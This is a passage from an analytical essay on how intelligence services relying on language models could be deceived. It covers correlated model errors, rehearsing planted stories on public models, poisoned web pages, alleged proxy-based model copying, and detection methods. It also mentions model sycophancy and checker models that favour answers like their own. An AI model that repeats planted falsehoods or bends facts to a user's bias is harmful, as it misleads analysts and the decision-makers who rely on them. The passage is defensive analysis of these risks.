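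Bunn added that numbers can also protect against a traitor. One turncoat is a serious problem among five guards but probably not among 20. Similarly, an intelligence service with a single source in a foreign ministry has no defence if that source is a double agent, but a service with six can notice that one keeps disagreeing with the rest.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

An agency can add a second language model far more quickly than it can recruit a second spy. But the more often models from different companies make the same mistakes, the less useful the second model is as a check on the first.

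*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which gave four choices per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, where most questions had ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

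In one pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. An agency that bought both would in effect have had only one model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) confirmed the trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 130 models and a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They grouped the models by ability, compared each one only with models from other developers, and found that more capable groups made more similar mistakes. They also had models grade one another's answers, and each model tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a problem for any agency that has a second model check the first one's drafts, because the checker will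 tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

#### Similar ideas

Analysts also ask models for possibilities, such as what a fenced compound might contain. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer and found that responses from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar, on a scale that compares meaning. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most called it a river and a smaller group called it a weaver.

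Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look fairly similar. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for near-repetition. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the answers still compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of rarer ideas, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

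This is mildly encouraging for analysts. If "missile store" is among a model's rare answers about the compound, an analyst who asks for many unlikely explanations may find it, perhaps more reliably than by asking a second model the same question.

#### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge what followed from short texts, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The formula for correlated judges that equated ten teams with 1.8 independent ones equated the nine models with 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. For human annotators, it gave 4.0 to 5.8. On the main set of 1,000 questions, all nine models agreed on 319 and were wrong on 29 of those, or one in eleven. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included many questions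 on which people disagree, so the result may overstate how much the models' errors overlap on plain matters of fact.

Redundancy does not help much more with Colombian law, where questions have right answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting discarded correct answers held by a minority, much as counting agencies discounted the Energy Department's view of the tubes.

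Results from software are more hopeful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents wrote several versions of the same programs, and a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had been independent, and the choice of models mattered a great deal.

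A model's maker is a poor guide to that choice. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that similarity of writing is a better guide. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which shows how many patterns the texts share. In separate tests, the pairs that wrote least alike had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that wrote most alike.

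Tieman and Markou also corrected for wrong answers that every model tends to choose. The remaining excess agreement was modest, between 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Models may therefore be less alike than the raw figures suggest, and much of their agreement may come from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. This gives an intelligence service little reassurance, because a deceiver tries to create that kind of wrong answer.

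### Three models and one lie

Suppose an agency puts its question to three models, and a planted story has a 30% chance of fooling each one. If their errors are independent, the story fools all three 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the three are really one model under different names, it fools them all 30% of the time. If they act as one model half the time and err independently the other half, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the story fools all three about 16% of the time.

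| Relation between the models | All three fooled | At least two fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 22% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 26% |
| The same model | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows that a majority vote barely helps, even with independent models. The benefit comes from having a person look at the evidence whenever the models disagree. With a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the risk of an unnoticed deception roughly in half.

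The assumed correlation is slightly higher than the averages Kohli measured, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.39. At 0.39, the story would fool all three models 13% of the time. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports 0.52 for five models, but that figure includes agreement on correct answers, which any group of accurate models will show.

All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and models may differ more, or less, when somebody is trying to fool them. Chen and colleagues' experiment with fabricated product pages hints that they differ more, since the attack never fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 and so could not have fooled every model in a group that included it. But that model also tended to reject a real product, so an agency that relied on it to detect deception would have had many false alarms.

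The models also need different material to read. If one search engine supplies all three with the same planted pages about the compound, and no genuine page contradicts them, the correlation between the models' errors may be close to 1 however differently the companies trained them. Giving each model a different search engine or archive would help, and so might giving one of them only imagery reports, because both changes add sources.

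### Buying from several vendors

The CIA already wants more than one AI supplier, but to keep its freedom of action rather than to guard against deception. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, according to Defense One. Two months later, Debora Pfaff recommended in the CIA's journal using several models together with human judgment so that analysts would not all reach the same conclusion.

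An agency may buy several models in case it loses a supplier or to avoid a shared mistake, and these aims lead to different purchases. If it is worried about losing a supplier, it benefits from models that behave alike, because it can switch between them quickly. It can also let every analyst use the same favourite and keep the others in reserve, but that leaves the community as exposed to deception as before. To avoid a shared mistake, the agency needs models that behave differently and has to use them at the same time.

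Dividing the ten teams, which each take a shared model's answer with probability 0.71, among three models would limit the damage somewhat. If the models' errors correlate at 0.5, the ten teams are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, up from 1.8 with a single model. With fully independent models, they would be equivalent to 4.5. Contracts with three vendors would therefore add less than a third of the protection that three unrelated models would add. The agency could improve on that by testing candidate models on its own past questions and choosing ones that fail on different questions, even if one of them is slightly less accurate.

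### What disagreement costs

Running a question through three models costs little compared with an analyst's time, but someone has to settle each disagreement between them. If each model is wrong on 10% of ordinary yes-or-no questions and their errors correlate at 0.5, they will split on about 135 questions in every thousand. Usually no enemy will have caused the split, and people who have settled a hundred harmless ones may well dismiss the next without checking it carefully. An agency could reserve the procedure for questions on which a mistake would do great harm, as the sceptics of 1974 suggested for the devil's advocate.

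A second human source or a second satellite is the addition most likely to expose a planted report. But recruiting a source may take years and can get people killed, and a satellite is very expensive, so it is tempting to buy more models instead and count their agreement as confirmation.

Some disagreements will remain after everyone has examined the evidence. American standards require analysts to record significant differences rather than blend them into a compromise, and agencies can add dissents in footnotes. A minister can then at least see that the evidence supports two readings. Recording dissent also delays the paper and leaves a busy reader to choose between the readings, which worried Betts.

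Leaders can also punish dissent. Curlee was on the National Security Council staff in January 2025 and asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to enter the United States. The council concluded that it had not, which undercut the administration's case in court. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed the council's acting chair after he refused to "rethink" the finding. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that a new acting director dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff in mid-2026. Curlee also reports that the administration fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over damage assessments that contradicted the president.

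The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and Curlee, a sharp critic of it, concedes that its review of an earlier assessment of Russian election interference found real problems. But firing people for a conclusion weakens redundancy largely regardless of who was right. Analysts in separate agencies, with separate sources and separate models, can all see which answer is safe. Fear then becomes a common cause of error that buying software cannot remove. This fear also helps a foreign deceiver, who can read in the newspapers what the leader wants to believe and plant evidence for it.

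## Does AI make analysts easier or harder to deceive?

AI helps both the people who make false evidence and the people who check it. It probably makes analysts harder to deceive about things that many sensors can observe, such as the number of tanks near a border, and easier to deceive about small matters they know mainly from text. An enemy's intentions, which Fortitude concealed, fall somewhere in between, because sensors can detect an army but not its purpose.

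### Cheap false evidence

Fortitude took teams of signallers, dummy landing craft and years of reporting by double agents. A language model could now write reports for 27 imaginary sub-agents in an afternoon, and image generators can supply the photographs. Meier cites a scenario in which someone generates pictures of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, so that an opponent misjudges how many there are. Methods that start from the outlines of a real vehicle work best, because they avoid the distorted shapes that reveal many fakes. Meier also thinks militaries could soon deceive opponents with satellite images generated from real map data.

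Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, has warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). According to a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, he described a contest to verify data as well as collect it, and mentioned that pranksters had used AI on his staff. He also wants to protect intelligence databases from hostile AI agents that could quietly alter them. A former CIA digital chief warns in The Cipher Brief that an adversary could make analysts' AI systems overlook important patterns, but gives no case of this happening.

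Making false evidence is easier than getting anyone to believe it. The Abwehr trusted Garbo because of his long record, which a new social media account does not have. As fakes become common, analysts should also give each item less weight. Suppose a photograph of missile launchers in a town has a 60% chance of appearing online if they are there, and a 5% chance if they are not. An analyst who starts with even odds and sees the photograph should think it 92% likely that the launchers are there. Now suppose an adversary posts a fake half the time, whether or not the launchers are there. The chance that at least one photograph appears becomes 80% if they are there and 52.5% if they are not. Seeing one should then raise the analyst's estimate only to 60%.

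An analyst who knows that a channel is full of fakes has not been fooled, but has lost a useful source. Flooding a channel with fakes is therefore better suited to making analysts unsure than to convincing them of one wrong answer, which was the aim of Fortitude South.

### Rehearsing on a public model

During the Second World War, the British could learn from decrypted messages whether the Germans believed a false story, but only after sending it. Someone trying to mislead an AI model can test the story first on the public version of the model that the target uses. Nobody has publicly documented an intelligence service doing this, so we can only infer how well it would work.

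Tikhanychev, who works for a Moscow technology company, points out in *Battlefield informatization* that developers of military command systems usually start from one of a small number of ready-made AI models, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. An opponent with a sample of the same model could study how it works, then supply information that leads the target's model to a chosen conclusion, without access to the target's computers. Tikhanychev considers this difficult but possible. He presents it as a research problem and reports no test of it against a military system.

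Foreign organisations can reach American models. In a joint warning in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, and used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

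The warning describes companies collecting answers to train their own models, so it isn't evidence that anyone has rehearsed a deception. But it suggests that regional restrictions would not stop a foreign service from asking a few hundred questions. The agencies also advise American developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. This could also mislead a service rehearsing a deception, but a few hundred questions would probably not trigger the warning signs the agencies list, such as heavy use by new accounts.

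#### How similar is the target's copy?

An agency's copy of a model can behave differently from the public one. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven platform in Operation Epic Fury. Someone who tested a false story on the public chatbot would have been using the same model family, but in different software.

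A rehearsal should best predict the real outcome when the falsehood is already in the model's parameters and the agency runs the version the deceiver tested. It is less reliable for planted web pages, because the agency's search software may return other pages. It is least reliable when the model will read the planted material alongside secret reports, because the deceiver cannot know what they contain, and one accurate intercept could discredit the false story.

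In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model's instructions and surrounding software also affected how easily planted pages fooled it, and did not always make it harder to fool. Updates add to the uncertainty. By the time a story perfected on Claude in January 2026 reached Maven's users, they might have been using ChatGPT or Grok instead.

Even a loose resemblance between the public copy and the agency's helps the deceiver, though. If a typical false story has a 30% chance of fooling each copy, and the copies' errors have a correlation of *r*, then a story that has already fooled the public copy will fool the agency's with probability *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.3. That is 65% if *r* is 0.5 and 44% if *r* is 0.2. The deceiver can't measure *r* without access to the agency's copy.

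A rehearsal also shows a deceiver only how the model answers, not whether an analyst asked the question, believed the answer or put it in an assessment. To learn that, the deceiver still needs a spy, an intercepted message or a visible reaction.

### Russian and Chinese writing on misleading algorithms

Russian military writers have a theory of this kind of deception, called reflexive control. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, defines it as giving opponents specially prepared information so that they voluntarily make the decision the deceiver wants. Soviet theorists began work on it in the early 1960s. They were interested in a commander's "filter", the concepts, knowledge and experience he uses to separate true data from false. The deceiver's main task is to find the filter's weak point.

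Long before ChatGPT, Thomas wrote that computers had become part of the filter and that the theory applied to them as well as to people. One of his Russian sources, the retired general M. D. Ionov, recommended influencing the enemy's "decision-making algorithm". Ionov's methods include publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine and holding exercises that look routine, so he seems to have meant a headquarters' habits more than its software.

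Another of these theorists, Colonel S. Leonenko, ranked opponents by how far each models the other's thinking. A side that ignores its opponent's behaviour has a "degree of reflex" of zero. One that predicts its opponent's behaviour, assuming the opponent isn't doing the same, has a degree of one, and so on. A deceiver who rehearses on a public model has a working copy of part of the target's filter. An agency that expects this and changes its own copy of the model is reasoning one step further than the deceiver. Leonenko also thought that computers could hinder reflexive control, because a target who can process more data and calculate more options can detect it more easily.

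Chinese writers discuss "counter-AI warfare". According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), the People's Liberation Army (PLA) newspaper, PLA Daily, argued in May 2025 for attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. PLA commentators also want planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys, and this fire exposed Blue's own positions. Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's artillery units when controllers stopped the exercise.

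This interest in military AI is widespread. Of the 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, 132 were about military AI, according to NDU Press (2025). CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the PLA has also asked suppliers for technology to generate and detect deepfakes. But the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Decoding China's AI-Powered ‘Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare’* (2024) warns that PLA doctrine often goes well beyond what the PLA can do. Most of the examples also concern cameras, radar and targeting. A coating that makes a lorry look like a different vehicle to a camera would not make a chatbot treat a false report about a general's plans as true.

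PLA writers worry about their own side's AI too. They want commanders to practise overruling bad AI advice in simulations that include deception. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that PLA Daily has also warned about sycophancy, the tendency of models to distort facts to suit their users' biases. Sycophancy would help a deceiver just as Hitler's expectations helped Fortitude. An analyst who tells a model that an army is probably just exercising may get that opinion back, supported by planted evidence.

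### Can a model find the contradictions?

The best argument that AI makes deception harder is that a model can compare far more reports than a person can. An archive of 500 reports contains 124,750 pairs, and no analyst has time to check each pair for a contradiction. Software could have checked every unit, place and date that Garbo, Brutus and Tate mentioned against the other agents' reports and against air photographs. It might also have flagged Garbo's two-hour transmission as far too long for a spy in hiding. A model with both Curveball's reports and his travel records might have caught his lie about the accident long before anyone confronted him in 2004.

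Test results for this ability are weaker than the argument for it. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an older experiment in which a team playing the enemy attempted nine feints. The software identified four and the human staff identified three, which is no real difference. No forces were hidden, and the software was not a modern language model.

Recent tests of language models give mixed results. The chatbots in NPR's test debunked most of the false claims, but fact-checkers had already exposed those claims. In a test by Chen and colleagues, the model that best resisted coordinated fakes also tended to reject a real product. Nitzl and colleagues tested a tool that handled contradictory material poorly. No model in these tests had to find a double agent's reports hidden in an archive.

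Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because honest witnesses often contradict one another. In an archive of 10,000 reports, ten of them planted, a model that flags 80% of planted reports and 5% of honest ones would flag eight planted reports and about 500 honest ones. Only about one flag in 63 would be correct, so an analyst checking them may give up before finding a planted report.

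The deceiver can also use a model to remove contradictions from the reports before sending them. Comparing the reports with one another will then not expose the deception, so the analyst needs evidence that did not come from the deceiver.

### What a service would lose without AI

An intelligence service could avoid all these risks by refusing to use language models, but it would give up a lot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

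The best people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. Adding bots did not help either. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a service would do better to choose a few good models than to collect many. Another benchmark supports the general finding, as the title of Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* indicates. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.)

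Analysts make similar judgments, and few services have enough excellent forecasters to cover every minor country. Speed matters too. Bradley said AI models, intelligence and cyber support helped special forces rescue a downed F-15 pilot behind enemy lines in April 2026.

However, these forecasting results come from ordinary questions, where nobody has set out to mislead the AI in particular. A tie on those questions does not imply a tie on questions about an enemy's war plans.

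### Does pervasive sensing end surprise?

Some military thinkers have long expected technology to make hiding impossible. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth." More recently, Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control official, worried that widespread sensors and data analysis would expose even mobile missiles and submarines. If they are right, most surprise attacks would become impossible, because nobody could assemble a large force in secret.

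This view fits Fortitude well. The Allies succeeded partly because they controlled most of what the Germans could see and hear. A modern deceiver has to worry about radar, infrared cameras, commercial satellites and passers-by with phones. If five sensors each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a fake, it would get past all of them only about 3% of the time. AI makes these sensors more useful by combining their results faster than any staff could.

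Edward Geist disagrees in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book about AI and nuclear war. He gives two reasons why computers cannot be counted on to lift the fog of war, both of which Lin explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). The first is that some of the data may be wrong because of faulty sensors or an enemy's disinformation. Analysts therefore need a theory of which data to discount, and they cannot simply get it from more data, which may be wrong too.

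Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Any set of sensor readings fits many possible situations on the battlefield. More readings rule some of these out but also make the calculation larger. In the worst case, the work grows faster than any realistic supply of computers, and the answer would come too late for a commander to use.

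Lin accepts the mathematics but notes that the result applies to the worst case, which a commander may never meet, and that an approximate answer often takes much less computation than an exact one. Both points answer the second argument well, because an analyst doesn't need a perfect picture of every vehicle in a country to decide whether one compound holds missiles. They answer the first argument less well, because deception makes bad cases more likely. An army will arrange nets, roofs and decoys specifically to hide its missile launchers, while clouds hide them only by chance.

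Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. A country knows its own forces better than its enemy does, so it can test decoys and other countermeasures against simulated attacks. He imagines "fog-of-war machines" that combine forged images, false signals and objects designed to fool AI classifiers, according to Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. They would often be meant to leave an opponent with several believable explanations and no way to choose between them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* points out that this might help preserve nuclear deterrence, because a country that cannot find its rival's missiles cannot safely attack them first.

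### Deception on a transparent battlefield

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of these views, and it supports parts of both. Drones and other sensors make it very hard to move unseen near the front, yet both sides still deceive each other. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls a night in January 2025 at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk. The Ukrainians did not know who held a trench, so Maurin pretended on the radio to be in it and called for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check.

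The Russians checked a doubtful report, as a careful service should, but their drone gave the Ukrainians instant feedback. An intelligence agency runs a similar risk when it sends an agent or an aircraft to verify a planted story, because a deceiver who notices will learn that the story has reached the agency.

Decoys also remain useful in the air. Maurin cites reports that half the drones in the swarms Russia launched at Ukraine were unarmed. A lens gives each of these decoys a radar signature close to an armed drone's. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, so a decoy can be worth launching even if the defenders suspect that it is one. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500.

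Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in their success. But he makes clear that he saw people react to the fake call, and that he is only proposing to fool automated classifiers in the same way. He also expects a system that has learned from confirmed decoys to recognise them. The evidence from Ukraine shows that deception can still work where there are many sensors, at least for minutes at a time, but not that an army could keep up a false story for weeks, as the Allies did after D-Day.

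Fortitude's invented army would be especially hard to fake today. Dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic would have to fool satellites with several kinds of sensor, and software could compare the supposed divisions with everything else known about them. Sensors would help much less against a deception like Egypt's in 1973, when Israel could see the army at the Suez Canal but misjudged its purpose. An attacker who can no longer hide such an army can still offer a harmless explanation for it, and a language model can now write many different versions of that explanation.

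## How can a service detect a campaign against its shared model?

A harmless explanation for a real army can fit everything the satellites show, so a service has to learn where the explanation came from to find out whether an enemy planted it. A language model makes this harder because it combines many sources into one fluent answer. American analysts already have rules for tracing and judging sources, but the main ones were written before anyone used a chatbot to draft assessments.

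### The American rules on sources

Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should describe whatever affects a source's credibility, including its access, its motives and "possible denial and deception". They should also assess plausible alternative explanations, and say whether a judgment has changed since the last paper and why. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the latest approval of these rules to June 2023, and the current version requires annual training in them.

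The rule on changed judgments could help expose a faulty model. If ten papers change the judgment of the same army within a month and none cites new evidence, an editor should ask whether the model has changed.

Under ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the "most original source" that has the information in a usable form. The directive also encourages a short statement of which sources matter most and which ones really corroborate or contradict each other. Such a statement in the 2002 estimate on Iraq might have shown readers that the information on mobile weapons plants attributed to "multiple sensitive sources" came mostly from one source, Curveball.

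An agency that cites a source that can change, such as a web page, must keep a record of it for at least a year. A year may be too short for a later investigation, since the CIA took more than four years to withdraw Curveball's reports.

Newer rules cover AI directly. Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard explains how to cite AI-generated material and calls on agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. But a footnote naming the model identifies only the program that wrote a sentence, not the source of the claim. Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), goes further by requiring agencies to register their models, audit them periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance. Agencies must also keep data traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

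Most of Directive 505 does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, so an analyst who uses one to check a point may leave none of these records. The rules may also change soon. In March 2026 ODNI was writing a new framework to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

### Does the analysis of competing hypotheses help?

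Richards Heuer's best-known remedy for jumping to conclusions is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits every explanation, because it cannot help choose between them, and ranks the explanations by how little evidence there is against them, ignoring evidence in favour. The analyst then checks whether the result depends on a few items that might be wrong, and lists future events that would change it.

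The method does not by itself correct for circular reporting. In the invented case of the missile brigade, three documents indicated that the launchers were in a repair depot, while a satellite image showed none there. If each item counts once, three items contradict the idea that the brigade is ready for action, and only one contradicts the repair story. The method therefore favors the repair story, although all three documents came from the same agent.

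Listing "the enemy is deceiving us" as a possible explanation causes the opposite problem. Almost any evidence is consistent with deception, so little counts against it, and the analyst may accept it for that reason alone.

American and British government handbooks recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses, but it has done poorly in trials. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use the technique or to work in their own way. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and each tribe's share of the population. Nine of the 25 who used the technique chose the most likely tribe, compared with eight of 24 in the other group.

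The technique led more analysts to consider which clues best distinguished the tribes: 20 of 25 did so, compared with eight of the 25 who worked in their own way. But only three of those using the technique took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the other group. The analysts' probabilities for the tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% without the technique and 177% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

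This result may be partly due to the analysts applying the technique poorly. They had half a day's training, and only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as the technique requires. Dhami and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with 24 people, in which the technique reduced bias among those with no analytic experience but not among those with some.

The British trial is a poor guide to deception because the analysts knew that the captured man, who had taken an imaginary truth serum, was answering honestly. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) came closer to real intelligence work in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* by using evidence from sources of varying reliability. Across six published experiments, including theirs, the technique brought little or no overall benefit and may have done some harm.

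#### Deception checklists

Heuer and Randolph Pherson's handbook of analytic techniques also has a checklist for deception. Analysts ask whether the adversary has a motive and the means to deceive them, whether it has done so in similar circumstances before, and whether it could control the sources. They then compare the evidence with independent evidence and check whether anything they would expect to find is missing.

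In the example of the fenced compound, the first few questions don't help much. A state that hides missiles has an obvious motive, and anyone can publish a web page, so the answers are the same for planted pages and honest local ones. Missing evidence is more useful. A fuel depot that had closed would probably have left older traces, such as safety notices, job advertisements or complaints about lorries. If the only three pages mentioning the depot appeared in the same month, the analyst has a reason to look more closely. This would not prove that the pages were planted, because a small town may have put very little online.

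### Tracing claims and counting their origins

One way to check a model's answer is to trace each claim in it to its earliest known appearance. An article in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA research journal The Next Wave, describes prototype software for intelligence analysts that automates the first step, matching a model's summary to its source documents. The software extracts names, relationships and claims from both, then looks for a match in the sources for each item in the summary. It marks direct matches in green, looser ones in purple and claims with no apparent source in yellow. The article gives no figures for how often the matching is correct.

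Such a tool can show that a model has invented something, but it would not expose a planted report, because an accurate summary of a false document would pass the check. Finding where the document got its claim requires searching older archives, which have gaps. For example, DFRLab found that Common Crawl had saved pages from the Chinese Glassbridge network without their articles. The earliest surviving copy of a claim may therefore not be the original.

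Grouping documents by common origin would probably do more to protect a judgment, because it corrects the number of confirmations. Software could compare wording, dates, citations and website ownership, then count documents that seem to share an origin as one. In the missile brigade case, this would reduce the probability that the launchers are in the depot from 96 percent to 75 percent. But translation and paraphrase can hide copying, and honest witnesses to the same event may use similar words.

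Current tools may struggle to help an analyst trace an ally's assessment back through a weekly summary to a single agent, because this requires combining facts from many documents. Another prototype in The Next Wave answered specific questions well but had trouble with this. If one batch of documents connects person A to person B and another connects B to C, the model may never connect A to C.

Other tools protect the files themselves. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. It recommends tracking data provenance, digitally signing approved revisions and using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code.

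These measures could expose an intruder who deleted the warning from a fabricator's report, but they would not have exposed Curveball, because his reports could have carried valid signatures from the agency that filed them.

### Asking the model the same question twice

Several proposed checks compare a model's answers under different conditions. The simplest is to ask a question with and without retrieved documents. If the model can't identify the compound without searching the web, but calls it a fuel depot after a search, the search results must have supplied the claim. An analyst could then remove the pages one at a time to see which ones affect the answer. But if three planted pages make the same claim, removing any one of them might change nothing, so it would be better to remove all the pages that seem to share an origin together.

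A model's answers with and without retrieval can differ even when there is no deception, because retrieval is meant to supply facts that the model lacks. If the retrieved text is deceptive, the answers may still match because the same falsehood was also in the training data.

Answers vary by chance, so each version of the question needs many runs, and somebody has to compare the results. A second model could compare them, but it would need checking too. *The Next Wave* used GPT-4o to choose the better of two summaries and found that it strongly favoured whichever came first. The study therefore counted a win only when the same summary won in both orders.

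An agency could also keep an old copy of its model and ask the old and current versions the same questions. If only the current version claims that an army exercises near the border every autumn, the claim probably came from the newer training data. It might still be true if the exercises started recently. The old copy could also contain a falsehood that someone planted earlier. The comparison is much less informative if the agency changes supplier, since models from different companies differ in many other ways. An agency that has to remove a supplier's products, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's, may also lose the old copy.

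Asking the model the same questions every month would show roughly when an answer changed. The performance tests that Directive 505 requires could include these questions. But harmless changes would cause regular false alarms. With 500 questions and a 2% chance that each answer changes for an innocent reason, an average of ten would change each month. The questions would also cover only the subjects that somebody thought of, which may not include the compound that interests a deceiver. The agency would have to keep the questions secret, because a deceiver who had them could avoid those subjects.

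#### Letting some analysts judge first

A service can measure a model's influence by having some analysts, chosen at random, record a judgment before they see the model's answer. Suppose four of 20 analysts who judge first think a compound is a fuel depot, compared with 14 of 20 who see the model's answer first. The model is influencing the second group, but it may be leading them to the truth if it has found a good source that the others missed. The service can therefore use the difference to decide where to investigate, but not to decide who is right.

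This check fails if both groups have read the same planted report, because they will then agree with each other and with the model. It also takes analysts' time, but it gives the service some judgments that the model has not influenced, which neither better filtering of training data nor a second vendor's model can provide.

### When most alarms are false

In the earlier archive example, only ten of 10,000 reports were planted, so almost every alarm was false. Suppose instead that 200 of the 10,000 (2%) are planted, and that a slightly better detector catches 90% of these but still wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 180 planted reports and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only 27% of the flagged reports are planted.

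The result depends heavily on how common planted reports are, even though the detector stays the same:

| Share of reports that are planted | Share of flagged reports that are planted |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 95% |

A detector is therefore more useful where deception is likely, such as on a handful of new web pages about a hostile state's military site, than on the whole archive. A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the two checks are equally accurate, 87% of the reports that both flag will be planted, but the pair will catch only 81% of the planted reports.

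When only 27% of the reports a detector flags are planted, a flag justifies a second look at a report but not deleting it. An agency that deleted every flagged report would lose 490 honest ones to remove 180 planted ones. One of the honest reports could be the only true warning, as King Hussein's was in 1973.

### James Angleton's search for Soviet deception

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, is the standard example of excessive suspicion. He had good reason to worry about deception, because his friend Kim Philby, a senior officer in Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had spied for the Soviet Union for decades. Graves (2026) recounts in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that Philby had also been MI6's chief liaison with American intelligence in Washington.

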